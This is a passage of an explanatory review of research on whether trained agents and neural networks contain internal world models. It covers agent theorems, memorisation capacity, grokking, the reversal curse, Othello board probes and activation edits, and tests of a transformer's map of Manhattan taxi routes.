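The agent must cope with shifts in every variable that influences its payoff, including variables it cannot see. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had an unfamiliar treatment. To keep assessing risks well without trial and error, she must know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms. An agent that copes with a few kinds of shift might need to know only part of this.

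The result has three further conditions. First, the proof covers only decisions that don't change the environment, such as diagnoses and forecasts. This excludes most of robotics, although Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend there. Second, the best decision must depend on how the environment behaves, because an agent for which one choice is always best doesn't need to learn anything about the environment. Third, the result holds for "almost all" environments, which excludes finely balanced ones, such as those where a variable changes the spread of the payoff but never its average. The reconstruction also covers only the causes of the payoff. If Y influences X, bets on Y show that X has no effect on Y, but not how X responds to Y.

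The theorem does not guarantee that training will produce such an agent. It implies that if the training data cannot settle the direction of cause between X and Y, no learning method can guarantee low regret under every shift in them. If a method could, its decisions would reveal the causal direction, which the data cannot settle. Richens and Everitt describe this as a causal discovery problem hidden in the task of adapting to new conditions. Extra data from the changed conditions can help, even without labels. For example, if X's readings change when warm rooms become more or less common, X depends on the warmth of the room.

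The model recovered in this way can answer questions about interventions but not about counterfactuals. An agent could predict recoveries with zero regret under every shift of this kind and still be unable to tell the drug that does nothing from the one that helps some patients and harms others.

### Agents that pursue goals in several steps

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, extended the approach to agents whose actions do change the environment. The environment has a finite number of states, and each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability. The agent always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other. Its goals are sequences of sub-goals, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. The theorem applies to any agent that achieves every goal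 of up to n steps at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. From such an agent's choices, an observer can estimate each probability P in the environment with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Suppose a robot faces a stiff door that opens on 30% of pushes, and an observer who doesn't know this figure wants to infer it from the robot's behavior. The observer offers the robot a choice of two goals, both of which involve pushing the door ten times and returning to it after each push. To meet the first goal, the robot must turn left before it starts pushing, and the door must open at most k times. To meet the second, it must turn right first, and the door must open more than k times. The robot's first turn shows which goal it has chosen.

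| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | Better first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | right |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | right |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | left |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | left |

With 10 pushes, an ideal robot first turns left at k = 3. The observer subtracts a half from k and divides by the number of pushes, which gives an estimate of 0.25. With 100 pushes, the robot first turns left at k = 30 and the estimate is 0.295. Repeating this procedure for every state, action and outcome recovers the whole set of probabilities.

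Even a poor agent's choices can give an accurate estimate of an outcome's probability if its goals are long enough. A robot that succeeds only half as often as the ideal one might switch anywhere from k = 2 to k = 4 in ten pushes, so the estimate could be from 0.15 to 0.35. With 100 pushes, it must switch between k = 28 and k = 32, so the estimate lies between 0.275 and 0.315. Rare events are the exception, because an agent can miss them and still do well. The estimated probability of a one-in-a-thousand outcome may therefore be wrong by a large factor.

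Richens and colleagues also tried the method on simulated agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.17, for agents with 500 steps of experience and goals of depth 10, to 0.03, for agents with 10,000 steps and goals of depth 200. The agents failed completely at some goals, so they did not meet the theorem's conditions. They had an explicit model of the environment and planned with it, although the recovery procedure used only their choices. The experiment therefore supports the procedure for extracting a model, but does not test whether an agent built without a model would acquire one.

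### Why short-sighted agents are exempt

The result doesn't hold for agents that only pursue goals they must reach with their next action. A stored list of the best actions would be enough for such an agent, because it doesn't need to know how likely each action is to succeed. If pushing opens a door 30% of the time and kicking opens it 20% of the time, the agent should push. The same is true if the figures are 90% and 80%. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can extract even a rough estimate of these probabilities from the choices of an ideal short-sighted agent.

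The agent that bet on Y also made one-step decisions, but its choices revealed p. This was because the referee told it q, so it had to compare an unknown probability with a known one. The robot's count of openings out of ten plays a similar role to q. A short-sighted agent compares the unknown probabilities only with one another, so it only needs to know their order.

Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent needs strictly more knowledge of its environment to cope with changes in it than to cope with new goals, including long-term ones. For example, suppose that pressing a button sets X and Y at the same moment, in the proportions given earlier. An agent can know everything the button does and still not know whether setting X by hand would affect Y.

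### Random choices and hidden states

The 2025 proof assumed that the agent never chooses at random and always sees the full state of its environment. Cifuentes (2026) removed both assumptions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, provided δ is below one half. Without that limit, an agent could choose between the two goals by coin toss and still succeed at least half as often as the best agent, but its choices would carry no information.

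Cifuentes also showed that much simpler goals are enough for agents that don't randomise. The observer can ask the robot to choose between one opening and an unbroken run of failures. Three failures in a row have a 34% chance and four have a 24% chance, so the ideal robot prefers three failures to one opening, but one opening to four failures. From those two choices alone, the observer can infer that the door's probability of opening is between 0.276 and 0.318.

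Oddly, the theorem extended to hidden states still holds in an environment where every state looks the same, so that the agent never knows where it is. This is because the goals have no deadline. A robot wandering blindly will sooner or later push the door ten times, and in the long run no other way of moving gives it a better chance of the required number of openings. It needs knowledge only for its first turn, when it must judge which outcome is more likely. Cifuentes notes that the agent needs to understand only the arithmetic behind that judgement, and may achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. The result could fail if slow progress were penalised. It does fail in some environments if the goals refer to what the agent sees instead of the true states, because an agent in a uniformly dark building could then be ideal without knowing anything about the doors.

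### Is a recoverable model an internal model?

Richens and Everitt conclude from their theorem that robust control requires "understanding", by which they mean learning a causal model. This goes further than the proofs, which establish only that an agent's choices contain the information in a model. They don't show that the agent uses that information, as it must if the model is to count as internal. Richens and colleagues acknowledge this. They prove that a model exists in the agent's pattern of choices, but don't claim that the agent plans with it.

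In the stiff door example, the observer's questions have only eleven possible values of k, from 0 to 10. A robot could store the right first move for each value, "right" for 0, 1 and 2 and "left" for the rest. The observer would extract the same 0.25 as before, so the robot would contain that information, but it would compute nothing from it. If someone oiled the door so that it opened on 60% of pushes, three of the entries would be wrong, and the list would be no easier to correct than the table of sums when people count in eights.

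The best reply to the objection is that an agent can't store a separate answer for every goal once the range of goals is large enough. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 100 combinations of state and action, so there are 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, sequences of ten combinations, repeats included, which is too many for any system to store an answer for each. But the number of goals alone doesn't establish that the agent uses a model of the probabilities. A list of the best next step from each state to every other has only 380 entries, and an agent could complete any of those sequences by following one route after another. Goals that offer a choice between two long sequences, each of which may fail, are harder. To choose well across all of them, an agent of limited size has to compare chances it has never compared before, and the obvious way to do so is to store the probability of each step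 and multiply. This argument relies on the agent's limited size as well as its competence, but the theorems place no limit on size.

The opposite error would be to infer a model from behaviour when the agent has none. Leonard Savage, a founder of decision theory, showed that one can attribute beliefs and preferences to any agent whose choices are consistent in certain ways. Richens and colleagues point out that one may be able to assign beliefs even to an agent that acts at random, so doing so is not evidence that the agent has learned anything. Their procedure avoids this problem because it recovers the environment's true probabilities and a randomly acting agent would not be competent enough to qualify. However, it can miss an accurate model if the agent plans too badly with it to pass the competence test.

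The theorems don't establish whether an agent exercises counterfactual control, which means choosing an action by working out what each available action would bring about, including actions not seen in training. Despite its name, counterfactual control requires answers only at the level of intervention, because the agent is considering choices it hasn't made yet. A robot that uses a stored list and a robot that calculates can make identical choices on every question the observer asks. To tell them apart, someone has to change the door or look inside the robot.

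## How does training turn stored examples into a rule?

Researchers who look inside small networks during training have watched some of them switch from storing a list of answers to calculating them. The change needs explaining because a large network could have kept the list. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, ran the random-label experiment that Freeborn recounts. Their image classifier had 1.6 million parameters and sorted small photographs into ten categories. It correctly classified about 86% of new photographs after training on the real labels, but only 9.8%, about the same as guessing, after training on random ones. Training on random labels took only slightly longer.

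So the network's size and design don't determine whether it memorises. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that the result also rules out a standard explanation of generalisation, that a learner does well on new data because it can only represent simple functions. This network could represent any labelling of its training photographs. Many functions fit the examples, and how well the network generalises depends on which of them training tends to find. Researchers call this tendency the learner's inductive bias.

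### Why some examples have to be memorised

Memorising is sometimes the best a learner can do. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defines how far a learner has memorised the label of example i as a difference between two probabilities:

mem(i) = P(right on i after training with i) − P(right on i after training without i)

Suppose a collection of n bird photographs includes hundreds of robins and a single kakapo, whose label can't be inferred from the other photographs. Storing that label is useless if kakapos are so rare that the learner will never be given another, but it may well help if they make up about one in n of all bird photographs, because another could easily appear. One photograph isn't enough to determine which is the case, so the learner does best by storing every such label, even though some will never be useful.

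Feldman calculates how much accuracy a learner loses if it doesn't fit examples that are the only ones of their type. The calculation assumes 50,000 types of item whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the second most common type is half as common as the first, the third a third as common, and so on. In a sample of 50,000 items, about 17% are the only example of their type. With ten equally common labels, even the best learner gets about 15% wrong, and a learner that fails to fit these examples loses about 7 more percentage points of accuracy.

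According to the 2025 survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, experiments on images and text support Feldman's theory, but it is unclear how far these results extend to more typical datasets. The theory also assumes that a rare example's label cannot be predicted from the other examples. This is true of names and birthdays, but not of sums, because one procedure works for both rare and common cases.

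### How much a language model can store

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured storage by training models on sequences that contain no rule to find. Each sequence had 64 tokens, drawn at random from a set of 2,048. A random token from this set carries 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704. No model can do better than that on a new sequence. If a model does better on the sequences it trained on, the difference is what it has stored:

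bits memorised = 704 × N − total surprisal of the N training sequences

Morris and colleagues increased N until this number stopped rising. A model with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at about 25 million bits, enough to store about 36,000 complete sequences. Across models of up to 20 million parameters, the limit was about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 binary digits instead of 16 raised the average limit only from 3.51 to 3.83.

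Other studies give lower figures. *Physics of Language Models* (2024), by Allen-Zhu and Li, estimates 2 bits per parameter for invented facts that each appeared 1,000 times in training. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the random-data test on another family of small transformers and found about 0.8 bits per parameter.

If the figure of 3.6 bits per parameter holds for larger models, a model with 8 billion parameters can store 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of that size trained on about 7 terabytes of text, roughly 2,000 times as much. Even if the text could be compressed tenfold, the model would have room for only about half a percent of it. So the model can't simply be a store of its training data, although it can hold a great many facts.

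Morris and colleagues also trained models on real text. Performance on new text began to improve once the dataset exceeded the model's capacity, and the models then memorised less about each passage. They suggest that a model without room for every example may have to share information between examples. When given the start of a passage, models trained on the largest datasets could complete unseen passages word for word about as often as training passages, so a word-for-word completion is weak evidence that a model has stored the passage.

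### Grokking

Networks with plenty of capacity sometimes learn a rule too, so limited capacity can't be the only reason for learning one. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer with about 400,000 parameters to fill in tables for operations such as division modulo 97. They represented each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the network had no digits to work with.

Given half of the division table, the network got nearly all of those entries right within 1,000 steps, where a step is one adjustment of the parameters. On the other half, it showed very little improvement over guessing until about 100,000 steps, and it took close to a million to get nearly everything right. Power and colleagues called this delayed generalisation "grokking". (Morris and colleagues borrow the word for the improvement that comes with a larger dataset, but Power's network improved on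 the same data.)

The delay grows quickly as data become scarce. On one table, when the network had between 25% and 30% of the entries, removing another 1% of the data added 40–50% to the training time. For some tables, the network did not learn the rule. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, it only memorised the entries it was given, even when it had 95% of them.

### The rule inside the network

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer on 30% of the pairs in the addition table modulo 113. A 58-character program can reproduce the full table. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, they worked out what the transformer had learned when it grokked the task.

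The method resembles a clock face with 113 marks. To add 100 and 50, turn the hand 100 marks and then another 50. It passes the top and stops at 37. The network does the equivalent with sines and cosines:

1. It turns each number into an angle. For a whole number k, called the frequency, let w = 2πk/113. The network represents a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b in the same way.
2. It combines the two angles using the identities cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
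3. For each possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)) by a similar identity. This equals 1 if c is correct, because the angle is then a whole number of turns, and is smaller otherwise.
4. It adds up the results for several frequencies. The answer with the highest total wins.

With only the frequency k = 1, the wrong answer 38 would score 0.998, almost as much as the correct answer, 37. The network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, 37 scores 5 and 38 scores about −2.

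To test this explanation, Nanda and colleagues deleted parts of the network's output. Removing any one of the five frequencies made the network perform much worse, while keeping only those five cut the average surprisal of the right answers by 70%. The network had a rule that covered the 70% of pairs it had never seen. The rule is narrow, though, because the number 113 is built into every angle. A person who adds on a clock face can switch to one with 112 marks, but this network would need retraining. Training can also produce other rules. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which different training settings led to different circuits, or internal mechanisms, for the same task.

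The rule developed gradually, even though the test score jumped suddenly. Nanda and colleagues deleted the five frequencies from partly trained versions of the network and measured how well each version still did on its training pairs. During the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network was memorising and didn't use these frequencies. Over the next 8,000, it relied on them more and more, though its test score hardly moved. Between about 9,400 and 14,000 passes, it lost the memorised answers and its test score rose sharply. For most of the delay, the network contained both a store of answers and a developing rule. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) confirms this timing for addition modulo 31, where the circuit also formed during the delay.

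### Why the cheaper rule wins

Nanda and colleagues trained their network with weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. In effect, training then minimises

average surprisal + (α/2) × (sum of the squared parameters)

where α sets the strength of the decay. A network that already gets every training example right can still reduce its surprisal by giving the right answers higher scores. But higher scores usually require larger parameters, which the second term penalises.

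Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* that weight decay favours whichever circuit produces high scores with the smallest parameters. A memorising circuit needs larger parameters as it stores more examples, while a circuit for the rule does not. As with description length, the rule therefore needs smaller parameters than memorising only if the number of examples passes a threshold. Grokking happens when the rule needs smaller parameters but the network learns it more slowly, so it memorises first.

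This explanation predicted two effects that had not been reported before, and Varma and colleagues observed both. A network that had grokked went back to memorising when they trained it further on a small enough dataset. A network trained on a dataset near the threshold improved late but only partly, to a test accuracy of 83%.

Work from 2026 explains more about the timing. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) summarises a proof by Boursier and colleagues that training has two stages. At first the pressure to fit the examples far outweighs weight decay, so the network fits them quickly. Weight decay then becomes the main force and slowly moves the network towards a solution with smaller parameters. Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, calculates that under weak decay, the length of the delay is proportional to

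(1 − β)/(ηλ)

where η is the size of each training step, λ is the strength of weight decay, and β is the momentum, which sets how much earlier steps carry over into the next. Halving the weight decay therefore doubles the delay. Kim's measurements on modular addition follow this formula.

The strength of weight decay can also determine whether a network learns the rule at all. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) reports 7,560 training runs on addition modulo 23, with different step sizes and amounts of decay. Some networks grokked, some only memorised, some learned the training examples and then lost them, and some never learned them. A network can be left with its memorised answers when decay is weak, and strong decay can erase what it has learned. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) describes weight decay as a threshold for forming the sine and cosine structure.

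Researchers still disagree about whether grokking requires weight decay. Nanda and colleagues' networks grokked only with weight decay or another form of regularisation (a measure that discourages overfitting), but Power and colleagues had turned weight decay off for their million-step run. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found grokking even in linear regression, and *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) argues that generalisation can be delayed without any weight decay. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) lists several other explanations, including the size of the parameters at the start of training. It seems likely that several pressures push networks towards more efficient solutions, and that weight decay is the easiest to adjust. The efficiency argument explains why a rule can replace stored examples, but it doesn't fully explain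 when this happens.

### Rules that reach only some facts

A language model also needs rules that work on facts it has stored. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained eight-layer transformers on invented facts and some of the conclusions that follow from them. One task was to chain two facts. For example, "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964" imply that Barack's wife was born in 1964. The transformers had to answer without writing out the intermediate step.

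The training data described 2,000 invented entities with 20 facts each. For 95% of the facts, it also included many conclusions that combined two of them. The remaining 5% appeared only as single facts. The network fitted its training data after about 14,000 training steps, but at that point it got at most 9% of new conclusions from the first group right. After roughly 50 times as much training, it got nearly all of them right. Even after 2 million steps, it had not learned to combine facts from the second group.

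Wang and colleagues traced this failure to where the network stores its facts. The lower layers use "Barack" and "wife" to find Michelle, and the upper layers use "Michelle" and "born" to find 1964. Information moves only upwards through the layers, so the second step can use a fact only if the upper layers have a copy of it. Training creates that copy only for facts that serve as the second step in some training example. The network had learned the rule but couldn't apply it to facts stored only in the lower layers.

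The second task was to compare two entities, for instance by age. This time the network succeeded with facts it had seen only on their own. It looked up both ages in parallel in its lower layers, so it needed only one stored copy of each. In a harder version, the training data omitted some entities' ages and gave only comparisons of those entities with others. The trained network answered 99.3% of the test questions, and its internals showed that it had inferred most of the missing ages, which it could not have recalled from the training data.

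Efficiency also helps to explain these results. One version of the chaining task had 7.2 conclusions for every fact, or about 38,000 facts and 274,000 conclusions. A network that memorises has to store all 312,000, whereas one that uses the rule needs at most two copies of the facts, or 76,000 items. When Wang and colleagues raised the ratio to 18, the delay almost disappeared, but adding more entities at a fixed ratio did not shorten it. They conclude that the mix of data matters more than the amount, contrary to the idea of a critical dataset size. The two findings are compatible, because in modular addition every extra example is another case of the same rule, while extra entities bring new facts that the network must store whether it memorises or uses the rule.

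Long training may matter less than Wang and colleagues believed. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) studied transformers that reuse the same parameters in several layers. On familiar kinds of data, networks that had not grokked followed the same reasoning path as those that had. The paper also found that grokking and acquiring the general circuit can each happen without the other.

### The reversal curse

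A language model may be able to recall a fact only in the order it was trained on. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3, a language model from 2020, on invented facts. Thirty of these facts, each with 30 paraphrases, put the description before the name, as in "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne". The model was right 96.7% of the time when given the description and asked for the name, but 0.1% of the time when given the name and asked for the description. Another 30 facts put the name first. On these, the model scored 50.0% in the trained direction and 0.0% in reverse, where it gave the right name no higher a probability than a random one.

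Because the facts were invented, the model could not have already been trained on them in reverse order. A second test used real celebrities, whose family relationships may be stated in either order in training text. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given a parent it had named correctly, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. This evidence is weaker because nobody outside OpenAI knew what text GPT-4 was trained on, and its developers may have trained it to avoid questions about private individuals.

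The models could reverse a fact given in the prompt, so they had partly learned the rule that if A is B, then B is A. But training on a fact in one order did not enable them to recall it in the other.

Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, report that the reversal curse persists even in models trained on trillions of tokens. They attribute this to Zipf's law, since most facts are rare and the text may never give them in both orders. Changing the training method helps more than adding data. Golovneva and colleagues trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and greatly improved their performance on reversal tasks. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama, trained on next-token prediction,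 scored 0%.

The curse therefore results from how developers usually train language models, and other training methods can reduce it. But a model that answers in both directions may have stored the fact twice, which would still be recall. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) examined how the curse relates to two-way training.

### Storage and rules in the same network

Zhang and colleagues also gave random labels to only some of the photographs. The networks fitted all the labels, right and wrong, and still classified new photographs better than chance unless nearly every label was random. They must have stored the wrong labels while learning something general from the right ones. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* cites similar findings for modular arithmetic, where one network contains both memorising and generalising parts.

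Large language models may rely on different kinds of training documents for different types of question. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) argues that reasoning draws on procedural knowledge, which is knowledge of how to do something, such as solve an equation. If so, a model's answer to a reasoning question should depend on documents that demonstrate the method, even if none of them contains the answer, while its answer to a factual question should depend more on documents that state the fact. Researchers can investigate this with influence functions, which estimate how much a given training document affects a given answer.

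The same model can therefore recall a composer's name and calculate a sum. Researchers have to determine whether it understands or recalls for each kind of question, and sometimes for each fact, because Wang and colleagues' network could use one fact about an entity in a chain of reasoning but not another.

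## How can one tell whether a network uses an internal model?

A system's choices alone may not reveal whether it calculates them or follows a stored list. Researchers can also look inside a neural network, where they can read and overwrite every activation. They usually search the activations for some feature of the domain, such as the position of the pieces in a game, and then change the activations that represent it to see whether the network's output changes to match.

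### Reading a board from the activations

The first step uses a probe, a simple classifier that reads a quantity off a network's internal activations. Researchers run the network on many inputs, record the activations at one layer, and train the probe to predict something they already know about each input. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of the activations, while a nonlinear probe has an extra layer of its own and can pick out more complicated patterns.

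Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, used probes on a network that plays the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black or white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A legal move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. Li and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves, each written as a list of squares such as "C4". They did not give it the board or the rules. On new games, its first choice of move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

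The Othello network could not have chosen legal moves by recalling whole games. Othello has four possible opening moves, and a network trained without any game that opened at C5 still chose illegal moves only 0.02% of the time.

A nonlinear probe could read whether each square was empty, black or white with an error rate of 1.7% at the best layer. On an untrained network, the same kind of probe got about 26% of squares wrong. This comparison matters because the moves determine the board, so a powerful enough probe could work out the board by itself from any activations that still carried the moves. Its success would then be little evidence about the network. If the probe had been working out the board mostly by itself, it should have done much better on the untrained network.

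Even a fair probe shows only that the activations are associated with the board. The network may carry this information without using it.

### Changing the board inside the network

An activation intervention changes a network's internal activations to see whether its output changes as the supposed internal model predicts. It applies Pearl's idea of an intervention to the network itself. Li and colleagues left the list of moves alone and edited the activations so that one disc changed colour according to the probe:

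x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

Here x is the list of activations, L measures how far the probe's reading is from the altered board, and α sets the size of the adjustment. Repeating the step makes the probe's reading match the altered board. The researchers had to edit several layers in turn, because later layers partly restored the original board from unedited activations.

If the altered board has N legal moves, those should be the network's N most probable moves. Li and colleagues counted the legal moves missing from the network's top N and the illegal moves included in it. Over 1,000 test positions, the average was 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, the edit reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. No training game could have contained those positions, so the network must have computed the legal moves from the board represented in its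 activations rather than recalled them.

### Mine and theirs

Linear probes had failed in this experiment, getting more than 20% of squares wrong at every layer. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the probes had been trained to read the wrong quantity, the colour of each disc. The legality of a move depends on which discs belong to the player about to move, whatever their colour. A linear probe trained to read "mine", "theirs" or "empty" was right for up to 99.6% of squares, compared with at most about 75% for one trained to read colours.

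The two codes carry the same information, but a disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "theirs" on White's. A weighted sum can't compute this, because it is the same "exactly one of the two" rule as in the example of the two-edged drug. So a failed probe is also weak evidence that the network doesn't represent a quantity, since the network may encode it in different terms.

When the board is described in the right terms, the edit takes a single addition. Adding the direction that stands for "mine" to the activations flips a disc on the network's internal board, which left an average of 0.10 errors instead of 2.72. Adding the direction for "empty" removes a disc, which left an average of 0.02 errors instead of 2.73.

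Nanda and colleagues also found that, from about the thirtieth move, the legal moves often appear in an earlier layer than the finished board. If the network derived the moves only from the finished board, the board should appear first. They suggest that a crowded board allows simpler methods, such as checking whether an empty square has the player's own discs around it. Editing the network's internal board still changed the moves correctly in late positions, so the network seems to use both methods at once. An activation intervention can therefore show that a network uses an internal model, but it can't rule out that the network uses other methods too.

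### A board assembled from local rules

A person follows a game of Othello by updating the board after each move. A transformer can't do this because information moves only upwards through its layers, which is also why Wang and colleagues' network couldn't chain some of its facts. The finished board from the previous move is in the upper layers, where the lower layers can't reach it when they process the next move. Nanda and colleagues note that updating move by move would take as many layers as the game has moves, and this network has eight layers for up to 60 moves.

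Researchers who traced the computation neuron by neuron in 2024 concluded that the network probably relies on a large collection of local rules. For example, one neuron in an early layer marks B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs" if B4 and C4 are occupied and a disc has just landed on A4. This rule doesn't apply to the same arrangement elsewhere on the board. It is sometimes wrong, and later layers then correct the result. Other neurons detect patterns of discs that make one particular move legal. Othello has 1,036 such patterns, and individual neurons in three of the layers detect about three-quarters of them almost perfectly. The researchers could not rule out that the network also contains a more compact method.

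This result shows that a network can use an internal model without representing the rules compactly. The network uses its model of the board to choose moves, even on boards that could not occur in a legal game. But a programmer could write the rules for flipping discs in a few lines, while the network's version is long and piecemeal, with rules tied to particular squares that would not help on a 10 × 10 board. Its description length is much closer to a table's than it needed to be, although the table contains rules of thumb instead of games.

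### Arithmetic and general language models

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) makes a similar claim about language models, which, according to its subtitle, solve maths with "a bag of heuristics", or rules of thumb that are useful but not always right. As part of the evidence, it describes which calculations activate individual neurons and which numbers each neuron makes more probable. One neuron in layer 30 is labelled as responding to calculations whose result lies between 4 and 6. The ten numbers whose probability it raises most include 5, 05 and 005, but also 948 and 891. Such a neuron would be useless alone, but many of them with overlapping ranges and patterns could together single out an answer.

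If this account is right, a model that adds correctly may be using rules of thumb rather than recalling the sum or carrying digits. These rules would be more general than a table of sums, because a rule about a range covers sums that never appeared in training. They would be less general than the clock-like method that Nanda and Chan's network learned for modular addition, which covered every pair of numbers at once. Errors would be likely where the rules are sparse or conflict.

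The Othello network was a small transformer trained only on games. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the exercise with seven language models, including versions of Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report that all seven learned the layout of the board as well as the game, with up to 99% accuracy in an unsupervised test that matched the models' features to the board. The models also learned similar features. This makes it less likely that the original finding was a quirk of one network. However, the result concerns what the activations contain, so it supports the first step of the method more than the second. The models also learned Othello from lists of moves rather than from ordinary text.

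### Taxi rides through Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) argued in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* that researchers had been too quick to infer an internal model from good predictions and successful probes. They represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets, and wrote each taxi ride as an origin, a destination and a list of turns such as "N, NE, E". They trained transformers to predict the next turn. One network learned from shortest routes between real pick-up and drop-off points, a second from nearly shortest routes that imitated the effect of traffic, and a third from random walks through the streets. The test rides used origin-destination pairs absent from the training data.

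All three networks did very well by the usual measures. Nearly 100% of their next turns were legal. A probe correctly identified the taxi's current intersection 91% of the time for the shortest-route network, 92% for the second network and 99% for the random-walk network. When the shortest-route network planned a new journey, it found the shortest route 97% of the time.

### Why legal next moves are a weak test

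Vafa and colleagues use a simplified version of Connect-4 to show that a program can make mostly legal moves without any information about the board. Players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full, and a move is legal if its column has room. On a board with 1,000 rows, a program that always gives each column a probability of one in seven makes a legal next move in more than 99% of positions.

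A longer sequence of moves can reveal the difference. Suppose that no column is full, and that column 1 has room for one more disc on board A and two more on board B. The same seven moves are legal on both boards, so a test of the next move can't distinguish them. The sequence "1, 1" is legal only on board B, so it can. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result in formal language theory, guarantees that such a sequence exists for any two positions that really differ. Vafa and colleagues call the set of sequences that first separate two positions their boundary, and build two tests on it.

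The **distinction** test takes two histories that lead to different positions. A sequence of steps separates the positions if it is valid from the first but not from the second. Recall is the share of these sequences that the network accepts after the first history and rejects after the second. Precision is the share of all sequences the network treats this way that really do separate the positions. The network accepts a sequence if it gives every step a probability above 1%.

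The **compression** test compares two histories that lead to the same position, such as two routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination. The same continuations are therefore valid after both. The test samples 30 continuations from the network after the first history and checks whether the network also accepts them after the second. The pair fails if the network rejects even one step.

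The two tests should be used together. The program that ignores the Connect-4 board accepts everything after every history, so it would pass every compression test, but its recall on the distinction test is zero. Vafa and colleagues also applied both tests to two of Li and colleagues' Othello networks, one trained on random games and one on championship games. A perfect model would score 1.00 on every measure.

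| Training data | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi: shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Taxi: nearly shortest routes | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Taxi: random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Othello: championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Othello: random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The well-known Othello network with an internal representation of the board passes the test. In both Othello and driving, networks trained on purposeful behaviour do much worse than those trained on random behaviour, probably because expert players and efficient drivers encounter only a small part of the situations the rules allow.

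### The reconstructed map and the detours

Vafa and colleagues next tried to draw the map implied by each network's routes. They had the random-walk network generate 6,400 rides between randomly chosen intersections. Their algorithm used real streets, adding a false one only when a ride would otherwise have been impossible. The resulting map contained streets that left an intersection to the north-west but ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers. As a control, they put random errors into correct rides at the network's error rate. The map drawn from those rides was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the network's errors came from an incoherent map rather than from occasional slips in using a good one.

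The detour test showed a practical weakness. The researchers sometimes replaced a network's chosen turn with the legal turn to which it gave the lowest probability. Replacing 1% of turns cut the shortest-route network's share of valid rides from 99% to 66%, and replacing 10% cut it to 6%. The random-walk network held up much better, completing 93% of rides with half its turns replaced and 51% with three-quarters replaced.

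### The map inside the random-walk network

Vafa and colleagues judged the map mainly from the routes. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked for the map in the activations of the random-walk network. For each intersection, they averaged the activations over many visits and subtracted the average for the whole city. This gave 4,516 directions, one for each intersection they could measure. They could then read the taxi's position on new rides by comparing the activations with these directions, with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections.

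To find out whether the network used this position, they moved the taxi. They chose an intersection X one turn away from the destination, and another intersection T from which a different turn would reach it. When the taxi arrived at X, they changed the activations h at one layer:

h′ = h + 1.5u_T − 1.5u_X

where u_T and u_X are the directions for the two intersections. In 93% of 200 test cases, the network then chose the turn that leads from T to the destination. It never did so without the edit, and did so in only 8% of cases when the edit used randomly chosen intersections.

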